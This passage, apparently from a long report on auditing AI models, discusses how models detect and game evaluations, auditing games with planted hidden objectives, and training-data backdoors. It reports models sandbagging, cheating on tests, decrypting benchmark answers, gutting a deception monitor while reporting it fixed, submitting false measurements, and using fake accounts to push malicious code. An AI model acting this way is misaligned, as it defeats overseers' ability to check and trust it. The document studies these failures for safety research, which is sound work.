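A compromise might give the auditor a budget, for example 10,000 yes-or-no answers and 50 full transcripts, with both sides agreeing on what happens if the auditor needs more. Another option would be to have an AI agent explore the model inside the enclave and release only a short report. The auditor would have to trust the agent's judgment, and the developer would have to make sure the report contained no secrets. Human auditors could also read the full results on the developer's premises, under physical security, but the developer would have to trust them with whatever they remembered.

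An enclave could therefore host real exploration, including white-box work. It protects the weights well, as long as the hardware stays secure. But it can't both give the auditor detailed, unexpected findings and guarantee that the developer reveals nothing beyond a yes or no.

### The five conditions for a sealed score

The parties can define "the model with this hash refused at least 980 of these 1,000 requests" as precisely as a warhead inspection requires, but they can't define "this model is safe" that precisely.

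Auditors can compare the score with a pass mark, but they have to choose the mark themselves. No model is known to be safe, so none can serve as a template. South and colleagues suggest that developers could compare two models on the same private test. This might show that a new model does better than an old one, but not that either is good enough.

These methods meet the identity condition best. A hash identifies the weights exactly, and a proof or certificate with each reply can show that the same weights are in use. A warhead inspector is in a weaker position, having to guard a container until the host dismantles the weapon. The methods still have weaknesses, because a compressed or whole-number version can stand in for the model, tolerances allow some cheating, and the filters and tools around the model can change.

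The fourth condition is harder to meet. With exact whole-number arithmetic, the same weights, input and random seed always give the same output. But test questions and real requests are different inputs. If the model can distinguish them, it may behave well only on the test, and the proof of its good score will still be valid.

A yes or no is enough for a regulator that has already decided that any model above the pass mark may go on sale. A developer that wants to repair the 20 failures needs more detail, as does an auditor who wants to know whether the failures have anything in common.

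## Testing models that can tell they are being tested

Even a perfect score leaves the failure rate uncertain. Suppose an auditor with black-box access sends a model 10,000 harmful requests, and the model refuses every one. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the auditor can reject any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate still standing is the solution of

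(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 10,000 clean trials the limit is 0.03%, so the model could still fail 300 times in a million uses. Getting the limit down to one failure in a million would take three million clean trials.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Auditors often break the first assumption on purpose by filling a test with the nastiest requests they can think of, which usually makes a model look worse than it is in everyday use. If the model behaves differently in tests, however, it can look much better than it is. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that all evaluation depends on test behaviour telling us something about behaviour in use. It gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which recognised a test and decided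 against misbehaving.

Suppose the model recognises 98% of the 10,000 tests and behaves well in those, whatever it would do elsewhere. Only the other 200 trials are informative, and the limit rises to 3/200, or 1.5%. If the model recognises a share *r* of the tests, the limit is

3 ÷ (*n*(1 − *r*)).

| Share of 10,000 tests recognised | Informative trials | Possible failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
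| None | 10,000 | 300 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 600 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 98% | 200 | 15,000 |
| All | 0 | No limit |

If the model recognises 98% of trials as tests, the auditor would need 500,000 clean trials to bring the limit back to 0.03%. The auditor also doesn't know which 200 trials the model failed to recognise. They may be the blandest ones, in which hardly any model would misbehave, and then even 1.5% is too optimistic. If the model also mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests and behaves well in those, the limit for real use falls from 1.5% to 1.2%.

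### Reading, asking and probing

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three main ways. The simplest is to read the chain of thought, the text in which many models reason before they answer, which sometimes includes remarks such as "this looks like a test". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests. But a summary of a talk by Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025), *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gives a figure of 1–2% for the same model. The two figures probably come from different tests, and such rates depend on the tests as much as on the model.

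Reading the chain of thought also misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down. Models that don't reason in text mention tests less than 1% of the time, but Li and colleagues note that these models don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

The second way is to ask models questions that reveal whether they can tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. From these scores, the researchers calculated each model's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation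 gives 1.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. All the models tested are older than GPT-6 and Claude Mythos 5, so the best current models may well do better.

The ranking is less reliable than the general result. Questions that worked well for one model worked badly for others, which could lower a score by up to 0.08. Every model that judged the transcripts also found those written by Claude models more like real use. Both effects can be larger than the gap between two leading models. The method also measures only whether a model can spot a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

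The third way, which requires white-box access, is to train a probe on a model's activations to distinguish test prompts from real ones. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), this worked to some degree in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A probe can find the difference even if the model's output never mentions it, but that information may not affect the model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues against treating awareness as a single ability.

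*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which trains two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. When Anthropic audited Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, the team checked these findings with other methods.

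### What the latest system cards report

Developers release each major model with a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic writes in the card for Sonnet 5 that the model was significantly more likely than earlier models to say it was being tested.

For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic also looked at activations. An investigator with tools for reading activations went through each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the results with those of earlier models.

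| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

If 43% of the tests were uninformative, only 5,700 of 10,000 clean trials would count, and the limit would rise only slightly, from 0.03% to 0.05%. But the uninformative tests may be concentrated in the scenarios that matter most. A scenario in which a model could blackmail an executive looks much more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does. If the model recognised every blackmail scenario as a test, the auditor would learn nothing about blackmail, even with thousands of clean trials on spreadsheets.

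The 43% also leaves out weaker signs of awareness and signs that the investigator couldn't connect to any choice. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's models show a similar trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra, which was already highly aware. The two models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that alignment got worse, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible, but similar scores can't establish it.

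OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes "metagaming" from "oversight gaming". A model is metagaming when it reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It is oversight gaming when it also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Only oversight gaming breaks the second assumption, although a model that metagames a lot is better placed to start oversight gaming.

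OpenAI also tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. A drop that large probably reflects a real change, but the 0% is hard to interpret without the number of trials. A hundred trials with no failures would still be consistent with a true rate of about 3%, and a thousand with about 0.3%. The true rate could be higher still if the model behaved better because it recognised the test. OpenAI later added to the card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

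### When outside testers couldn't reach a conclusion

In 2025, Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found low rates of deception. Fortune's *'I think you're testing me'* (2025) reports that Apollo couldn't rule out that the model's awareness of being tested was partly responsible. Anthropic replied that the model's recognising tests didn't undermine its view that the model was safe, but called it an urgent sign that the tests needed to be more realistic.

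A few months later, Apollo had more trouble with Claude Opus 4.6. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (gentic.news, 2026) reports that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing. But according to Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model was so aware of the tests that Apollo couldn't meaningfully assess its alignment. A pass/fail report would have recorded a pass, and Apollo could see that this pass was nearly worthless as evidence of alignment only because it had more information than the verdict.

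The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The models' behaviour alone can't settle this, since either one would produce the same clean transcripts.

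Tests of ability have a similar problem. A model may hide a dangerous ability in order to keep it, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes GPT-5 sandbagging to avoid having an ability removed. Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers.

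METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, got an inconclusive result when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The score depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. This shows that a model can exploit the way a test is built, which is different from behaving well because it has noticed that it is being tested.

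Outside testing is still useful despite these cases. Apollo also caught GPT-5 submitting false measurements to auditors and breaking explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. A failure is usually better evidence than a clean result, although a model might misbehave in a test because it thinks nothing there is real. Clean results need more support, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to provide it. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its trouble with Opus 4.6 is a good reason to ask for it. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* adds that outside evaluators lack time as well as access.

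### Turning the awareness down

With white-box access, a researcher can try to make a model less aware of a test and see whether it behaves differently. A common method has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations at one layer on a set of test prompts and a set of real ones.
2. Average each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations that roughly stands for "this is a test".
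3. Run the safety test twice, once normally and once while removing that direction from the activations.
4. Compare the failure rates.

If **a** is an activation and **v** is the direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces **a** with

**a** − (**a**·**v**)**v**.

This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Researchers can also add some of **v** to make the model more likely to treat a situation as a test, or subtract more of **v** than the activation contained.

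Suppose the model fails 0 times in 1,000 normal trials and 40 times in 1,000 when the direction representing test awareness is removed from its activations. Awareness may have been hiding a 4% failure rate, but the removal may also have damaged the model, as a random change to its activations might. A careful researcher therefore repeats the test with random directions of similar strength. If about 40 trials fail then too, the original result is weak evidence that awareness was hiding failures. If removing the awareness direction changes nothing, the model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, or it may represent the suspicion in ways the researcher missed.

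Li and colleagues cite several teams, including Anthropic's, that changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering such directions. Hobbhahn says in his talk that removing awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview and then studied what happened when it suppressed the internal signs. To correct a clean result for Mythos 5.2, an outsider would need the estimate that cheema complains is missing.

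*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a cruder experiment that needs only black-box access. peralice gave models a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, and in some runs added an opening line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with more safeguards.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
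|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An auditor whose tests were all as obvious as the labelled one would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of almost five. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and picked the change that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments. Across a set of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Fable 5.2 may have cheated less on the traps partly because it is better at recognizing them.

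### Could auditors make the tests unrecognisable?

Anthropic responded to Apollo in 2025 by making tests more realistic. Test designers can remove obvious cues, such as invented company names or a folder with exactly one incriminating email. Li and colleagues measure how recognisable each benchmark is and want testers to publish that figure beside the safety score. Readers would then at least know which clean results to discount.

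Designers can remove only the cues they know about. An automated auditor could rewind a conversation whenever the model mentioned a test and try a different message. But this selects for conversations in which the model doesn't mention a test, and white-box work has found that models can be aware of a test without saying so.

Developers can also build tests from real use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a simulation from more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a test comes closer to meeting both assumptions, because the tasks resemble real work and contain fewer artificial cues. A clean run of that size would lower the limit to about 56 failures per million uses, but Astra's run wasn't clean.

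Another method deletes the last reply from a real conversation and has the new model write its own. Li and colleagues tested how well this removes traces of the model that wrote the original. Even after they replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the original model's style still affected whether the conversation looked real. They suggest using conversations from the same family of models, which a developer will have plenty of.

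An outside auditor generally won't have real conversations to build tests from. These are the best material for realistic tests, but they contain users' private information and the developer's business secrets, so using them requires outside-the-box access. Real traffic also contains few of the situations that worry auditors most. For example, a company that has never let a model run its security systems has no records of how the model behaves with that power, so it has to invent test scenarios.

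Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes little. Telling Fable 5.1 in the prompt that it was in a benchmark barely reduced how often it cheated. Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about tests than Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on the Mythos Preview system card, says Anthropic attributed this mainly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should also behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and test awareness would be harmless in a model that followed them.

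This is hard to rely on because the effect went from 4 percentage points in Fable 5.1 to 27 in Fable 5.2, so auditors have to measure it again for every release. Awareness can also change during training. Li and colleagues report that the share of cases in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% as training went on, which is one argument for letting auditors examine versions from earlier in training.

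### Uranium can't notice an inspector

The inspector in the neutron protocol assigns the detectors at random because the warhead's owner, though not the warhead itself, can tell that an inspection is under way. Volkswagen's cars could detect emissions tests themselves. An AI auditor has to consider both the developer, who might prepare a special version of the model, and the model itself, which might detect the test.

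Hashes and secure enclaves help prevent cheating by the developer. For the model, the closest equivalent to the inspector's random choice would be to mix tests with real requests, so that the model must respond before it can tell which are which. The warhead protocol gets this uncertainty from a coin toss. With AI, the uncertainty lasts only as long as the model can't distinguish tests from real requests, and it may be better at spotting differences than the people who wrote the tests.

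This mainly breaks the fourth condition for a pass/fail check, that the item behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but it also weakens the others. The auditor and the developer can agree beforehand on "no failures in 10,000 trials", but agreeing on what counts as recognising a test is harder because the three ways of measuring it may give different results. The natural reference for comparison is the model's behaviour in real use, which the developer can observe and outsiders mostly can't. A hash still identifies the weights, but it doesn't show how the model behaves outside the test.

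For some failures, a pass/fail result is enough to act on. The nine bad runs of Mythos 5 would justify keeping it away from the open internet, whether or not the model believed it was being tested. Before acting on a pass, a regulator would want to know how many of the tests the model recognised as tests and how it behaved in those it didn't recognise. To find out, someone has to examine the transcripts and, where possible, the model's activations.

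## Experiments in finding a hidden objective

Reading transcripts and activations helps only if the auditor notices what is wrong. How often auditors do so is hard to measure on an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. Researchers therefore build models with a known fault and run an auditing game. One team trains a model to pursue a secret aim and hide it. Other teams then try to identify the aim without being told what to look for.

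Most of the task in an auditing game is working out what to check, whereas a warhead inspector knows which property she is checking before she arrives.

### One cause behind dozens of habits

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025). Their model had a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so that the language model learns to give more answers that score well. Reward models make mistakes, and a model that aims only for a high score will exploit those mistakes even when this makes its answers worse for the user.

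Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model in 2026, describe how it acquired this aim:

1. The developers trained it on synthetic documents about an academic paper that doesn't exist, supposedly by a research group at the University of Oxford. The fake paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models were meant to share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate in them. Others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
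2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences when it answered users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

The finished model had dozens of odd habits, all for the same reason. Besides adding chocolate to recipes, it asked for tips and broke coding conventions, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Anyone could write a pass/fail check for chocolate in recipes, but only after noticing that habit. Even a long list of habits wouldn't identify the model's aim, because the auditor would still have to see what they have in common.

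Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams in the 2025 study found the objective. Goyal and colleagues point out that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed.

### Weights, training data or both?

This result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks, because the successful team had two advantages. It could look inside the model and search the training documents that gave the model its aim. The team limited to queries could do neither. To find out which advantage mattered, the study would have needed one team with the weights but no training data, and another with the training data but no weights.

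Later experiments fill part of this gap by replacing the human teams with AI agents. An agent questions the model, uses whatever tools it has and writes a report. Researchers can run the agent repeatedly, whereas people can't repeat the exercise once they have learned the answer.

The agents' tools included a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features that each tend to respond to a recognisable topic. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* summarises the first round of this work, in which agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained on text that didn't mention the fake Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the tool may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. If so, the agents' apparent success with white-box access came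 partly from access to training data.

Anthropic's researchers therefore tested their own tool, which describes activations in words, without giving it or the agent any data that would reveal the hidden objective. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations across the answer, and found that some identified the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Anthropic reports that agents with this tool identified the hidden objective 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when they had other tools for reading activations.

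So white-box access can help without training data, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. An auditor could run the agent repeatedly. With a 13% success rate per run, ten runs would produce at least one correct report about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but someone would have to tell the correct reports from the wrong ones.

The conditions also favoured the tool. The researchers applied it at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they tried a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions often mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team also changed the marking scheme, because it thought the old one gave too little credit for evidence from activations. It tuned the new scheme on 22 reports that two members had marked by hand. The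 change seems reasonable, but it makes the result harder to compare with earlier ones.

Training data was very useful on its own. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the fake documents, often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. The tool for reading activations added nothing and was almost a distraction. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from later training and mostly looked there.

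In this game, the documents seem to have mattered more than the weights, perhaps because the answer was written down in them. Anthropic points out that a real fault might come from extremely rare data, or from no particular data.

### Fifty-six models and 14 secrets

A test on one model with one aim can't show how well a method works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests. Another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Others invent citations about AI safety or become far too peppy as a conversation goes on.

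The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 documents that described it. At first, asking many of the models about their behaviour was enough to reveal it. The team therefore collected the revealing answers, rewrote them to remove the giveaways, and trained half of the models on the rewritten answers alone. It trained the other half on the original answers too, as examples of what not to say, and these models became harder to catch. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

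The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

Three of the tools change the form of the conversation. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. The team tested each tool alone and with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for it.

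| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of the same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools did worse than the top three tools, which were all black-box. Whether the white-box tools beat ordinary chat depended on how the team had trained the model. With the weaker form of concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but made almost no difference for models trained on conversations. With the stronger form, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

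Good questioning also had limits. Text completion with a helper found more than 80% of the behaviours in the models trained on documents. But for models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a future commercial model would resemble.

Black-box access here also includes more than an ordinary customer gets. Someone with only a chat window can't write the start of the model's answer or make it continue raw text. A developer could give auditors both abilities without revealing any weights.

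### Clues that the agent couldn't use

The white-box tools performed poorly partly because the agent did not make good use of their results. One planted behaviour was to write code that handles only the test cases and present it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

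The same thing happened with clues from black-box tools. Summaries from Petri described one model's growing enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. They also came to rely on Petri, questioning the model about a third as often and pursuing the theories Petri suggested. Steering models towards honesty worked even worse, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have.

Sometimes a white-box tool made a large difference. On one model, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, but in 8 using the sparse autoencoder and 14 using a model trained to answer questions about activations. However, it found the bias in 15 runs using prefilling or text completion with a helper. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised only Anthropic researchers. User sampling worked because the model invented users who said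 they worked at Anthropic when it had to write the user's messages.

A more capable agent or an experienced person might get more from the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect part of the gap to narrow as agents improve. Their results are therefore better evidence of what a small agent could do with early versions of these tools than of what activations contain. But they are also evidence that giving an auditor more access doesn't automatically improve the audit. Goyal and colleagues also find that more queries or computing power can sometimes make up for less access.

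### Three saboteurs in a group of five

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the experiment couldn't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models among the five in a game at Anthropic. The other three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. When one of these three was asked to repair a program that monitored AI models for deception, it emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the program was fixed.

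An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge all five models. He got all of them right and estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company. Guessing by coin toss would give five correct answers one time in 32, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

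The automated tester alone exposed only one of the three models. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but its overall reports on the other two models left it out. Those two models had average misbehaviour scores no higher than those of the harmless models, which were also somewhat erratic. Bowman caught them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, one of which included a model's private reasoning about its "hidden goal" of sabotage.

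A sealed test that released only the average would have missed both of these saboteurs, even though the evidence was in the transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues note that the averages would have been enough if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's commercial ones. The auditor in this game didn't need access to activations, but did need the full results and time to read the strangest ones. The saboteurs were also easier to catch than they might have been, because the team hadn't trained them to avoid detection by auditors. A model that slightly underperformed, in ways that looked like honest mistakes, would be much harder to catch.

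### How reliable are tools that read activations?

AuditBench is the best evidence that skilled questioning can beat white-box tools. The evidence for white-box tools comes mostly from cases in which a model's answers can't reveal the problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but in about 8% when researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested. Questioning alone would not have revealed this misbehaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were hiding their abilities.

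Hidden knowledge is a similar case. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous information, then check that it can no longer answer questions about it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods for making models forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity, and most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Shone and Dunlap also found that reading single neurons, the smallest units of a model, can help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Part of their method compares each neuron before and after fine-tuning, so an auditor would also need the earlier version of the model.

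White-box tools make their own mistakes. The descriptions of activations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate sometimes include plainly false details, such as a phrase that never appeared in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. Anyone can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but there is no similar check for a claim about what the model was thinking. Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to describe, which makes the method impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens, and an agent can produce far more than that in one task.

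*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team, which develops many of these tools, was giving more attention to uses that could improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey argues that reading a model's output is becoming less informative because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

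This admission is significant because it comes from people with every reason to believe in the tools. It doesn't make black-box methods safer to rely on, since Lindsey expects those to get worse. Auditors should therefore use white-box tools mainly to find things to investigate, and confirm the answer in some other way, as Anthropic says it does.

### Planted aims and accidental ones

All these games share the weakness that someone planted the fault on purpose, whereas real models may acquire bad aims as a side effect of training meant to do something else.

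Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas an accidental aim might be spread through it. Their models also confessed readily before the team trained them not to, which suggests that they had some knowledge of their own behaviour. A model with an accidental habit may lack that knowledge. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques that got the saboteur models to reveal themselves might work only on models trained in the same way.

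In other ways the games may be too hard. AuditBench trained its models to resist questioning, but a model that picked up a bad behavior by accident might show it openly.

Some evidence suggests that these methods also work on faults nobody planted. Anthropic reports that one of its agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, as well as an unplanned tendency in Claude 4 models to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Nobody had planted this fault, but the team had already seen the symptom and could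 search the training data, so it was explaining a known problem rather than looking for an unknown one.

When the concern is deliberate tampering, a planted aim is the actual threat. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how an attacker could add poisoned text to training data to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it meets a certain trigger. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. An attacker could require two triggers at once, such as American code and the name of a particular company, so that ordinary testing would be unlikely to set off the backdoor. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no practical amount of querying can find some kinds of planted behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne consider both black-box and white-box methods for auditing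 models significantly underdeveloped.

### When the auditor finds nothing

An auditor who finds a secret loyalty can show the transcripts to anyone who doubts it, but finding nothing could mean either that the model is safe or that the auditor missed the problem. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little".

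As with the search for secret nuclear programmes, how much we learn from finding nothing depends on how good the search is. Suppose again that the chance of a hidden aim is 10% beforehand, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor would find 87% of hidden aims, the best rate for any group of models in AuditBench, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1.5%. If the auditor would find only 22%, the average for the hardest group, the chance falls only to 8%. The two audits would produce the same report, and the auditor wouldn't know which rate applied to the model.

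The task "find what is wrong" therefore has no natural pass mark. A regulator could instead set a pass mark for the auditors, requiring the same people with the same tools to find, say, nine out of ten planted behaviours before anyone relied on their failure to find a real one. This would expose weak auditors and stop a developer from getting a clean report by allowing too little access or time. But it would measure the auditors' skill only at finding the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant.

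Even the successful audit at Anthropic didn't clear the two harmless models. Bowman put the chance that they were saboteurs below 50% but above zero. One of them had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and in a real audit the team would have investigated further.

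## Measuring when access to model internals helps

Auditing games show whether a team finds a planted fault, but they rarely show which kind of access helped the team find it. Auditors were already arguing about access in early 2024. Casper and colleagues had argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She agreed that three of their five objections were true but denied that any of the five was a flaw in an audit.

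| Objection from Casper and colleagues | Answer from O'Neil |
|---|---|
| Auditors can try only a few of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter | She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people |
| Auditors can't study the parts separately, such as a filter and the model behind it | An audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where |
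| A system can pass tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Black-box explanations of a system's decisions are often unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm instead |
| The findings give little help with repairs | Repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who also did them would have a reason to look for fixable faults |

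### Is something wrong, or could something go wrong?

O'Neil usually wants to know whether a system already in use treats some people worse than others. The harm is in the decisions, and the company has records of them. If the records show that a hospital's software gives Black patients less care than equally sick white patients, the auditor has the answer without knowing how the software works.

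Casper and colleagues also want to know what a system might do in situations nobody has tried. It might contain a backdoor, or help with dangerous requests once someone has trained away its refusals. They point out that queries can prove a failure exists, but no finite number of them can guarantee there isn't one. Records of past use have the same limit, and a new model has no such records before its release.

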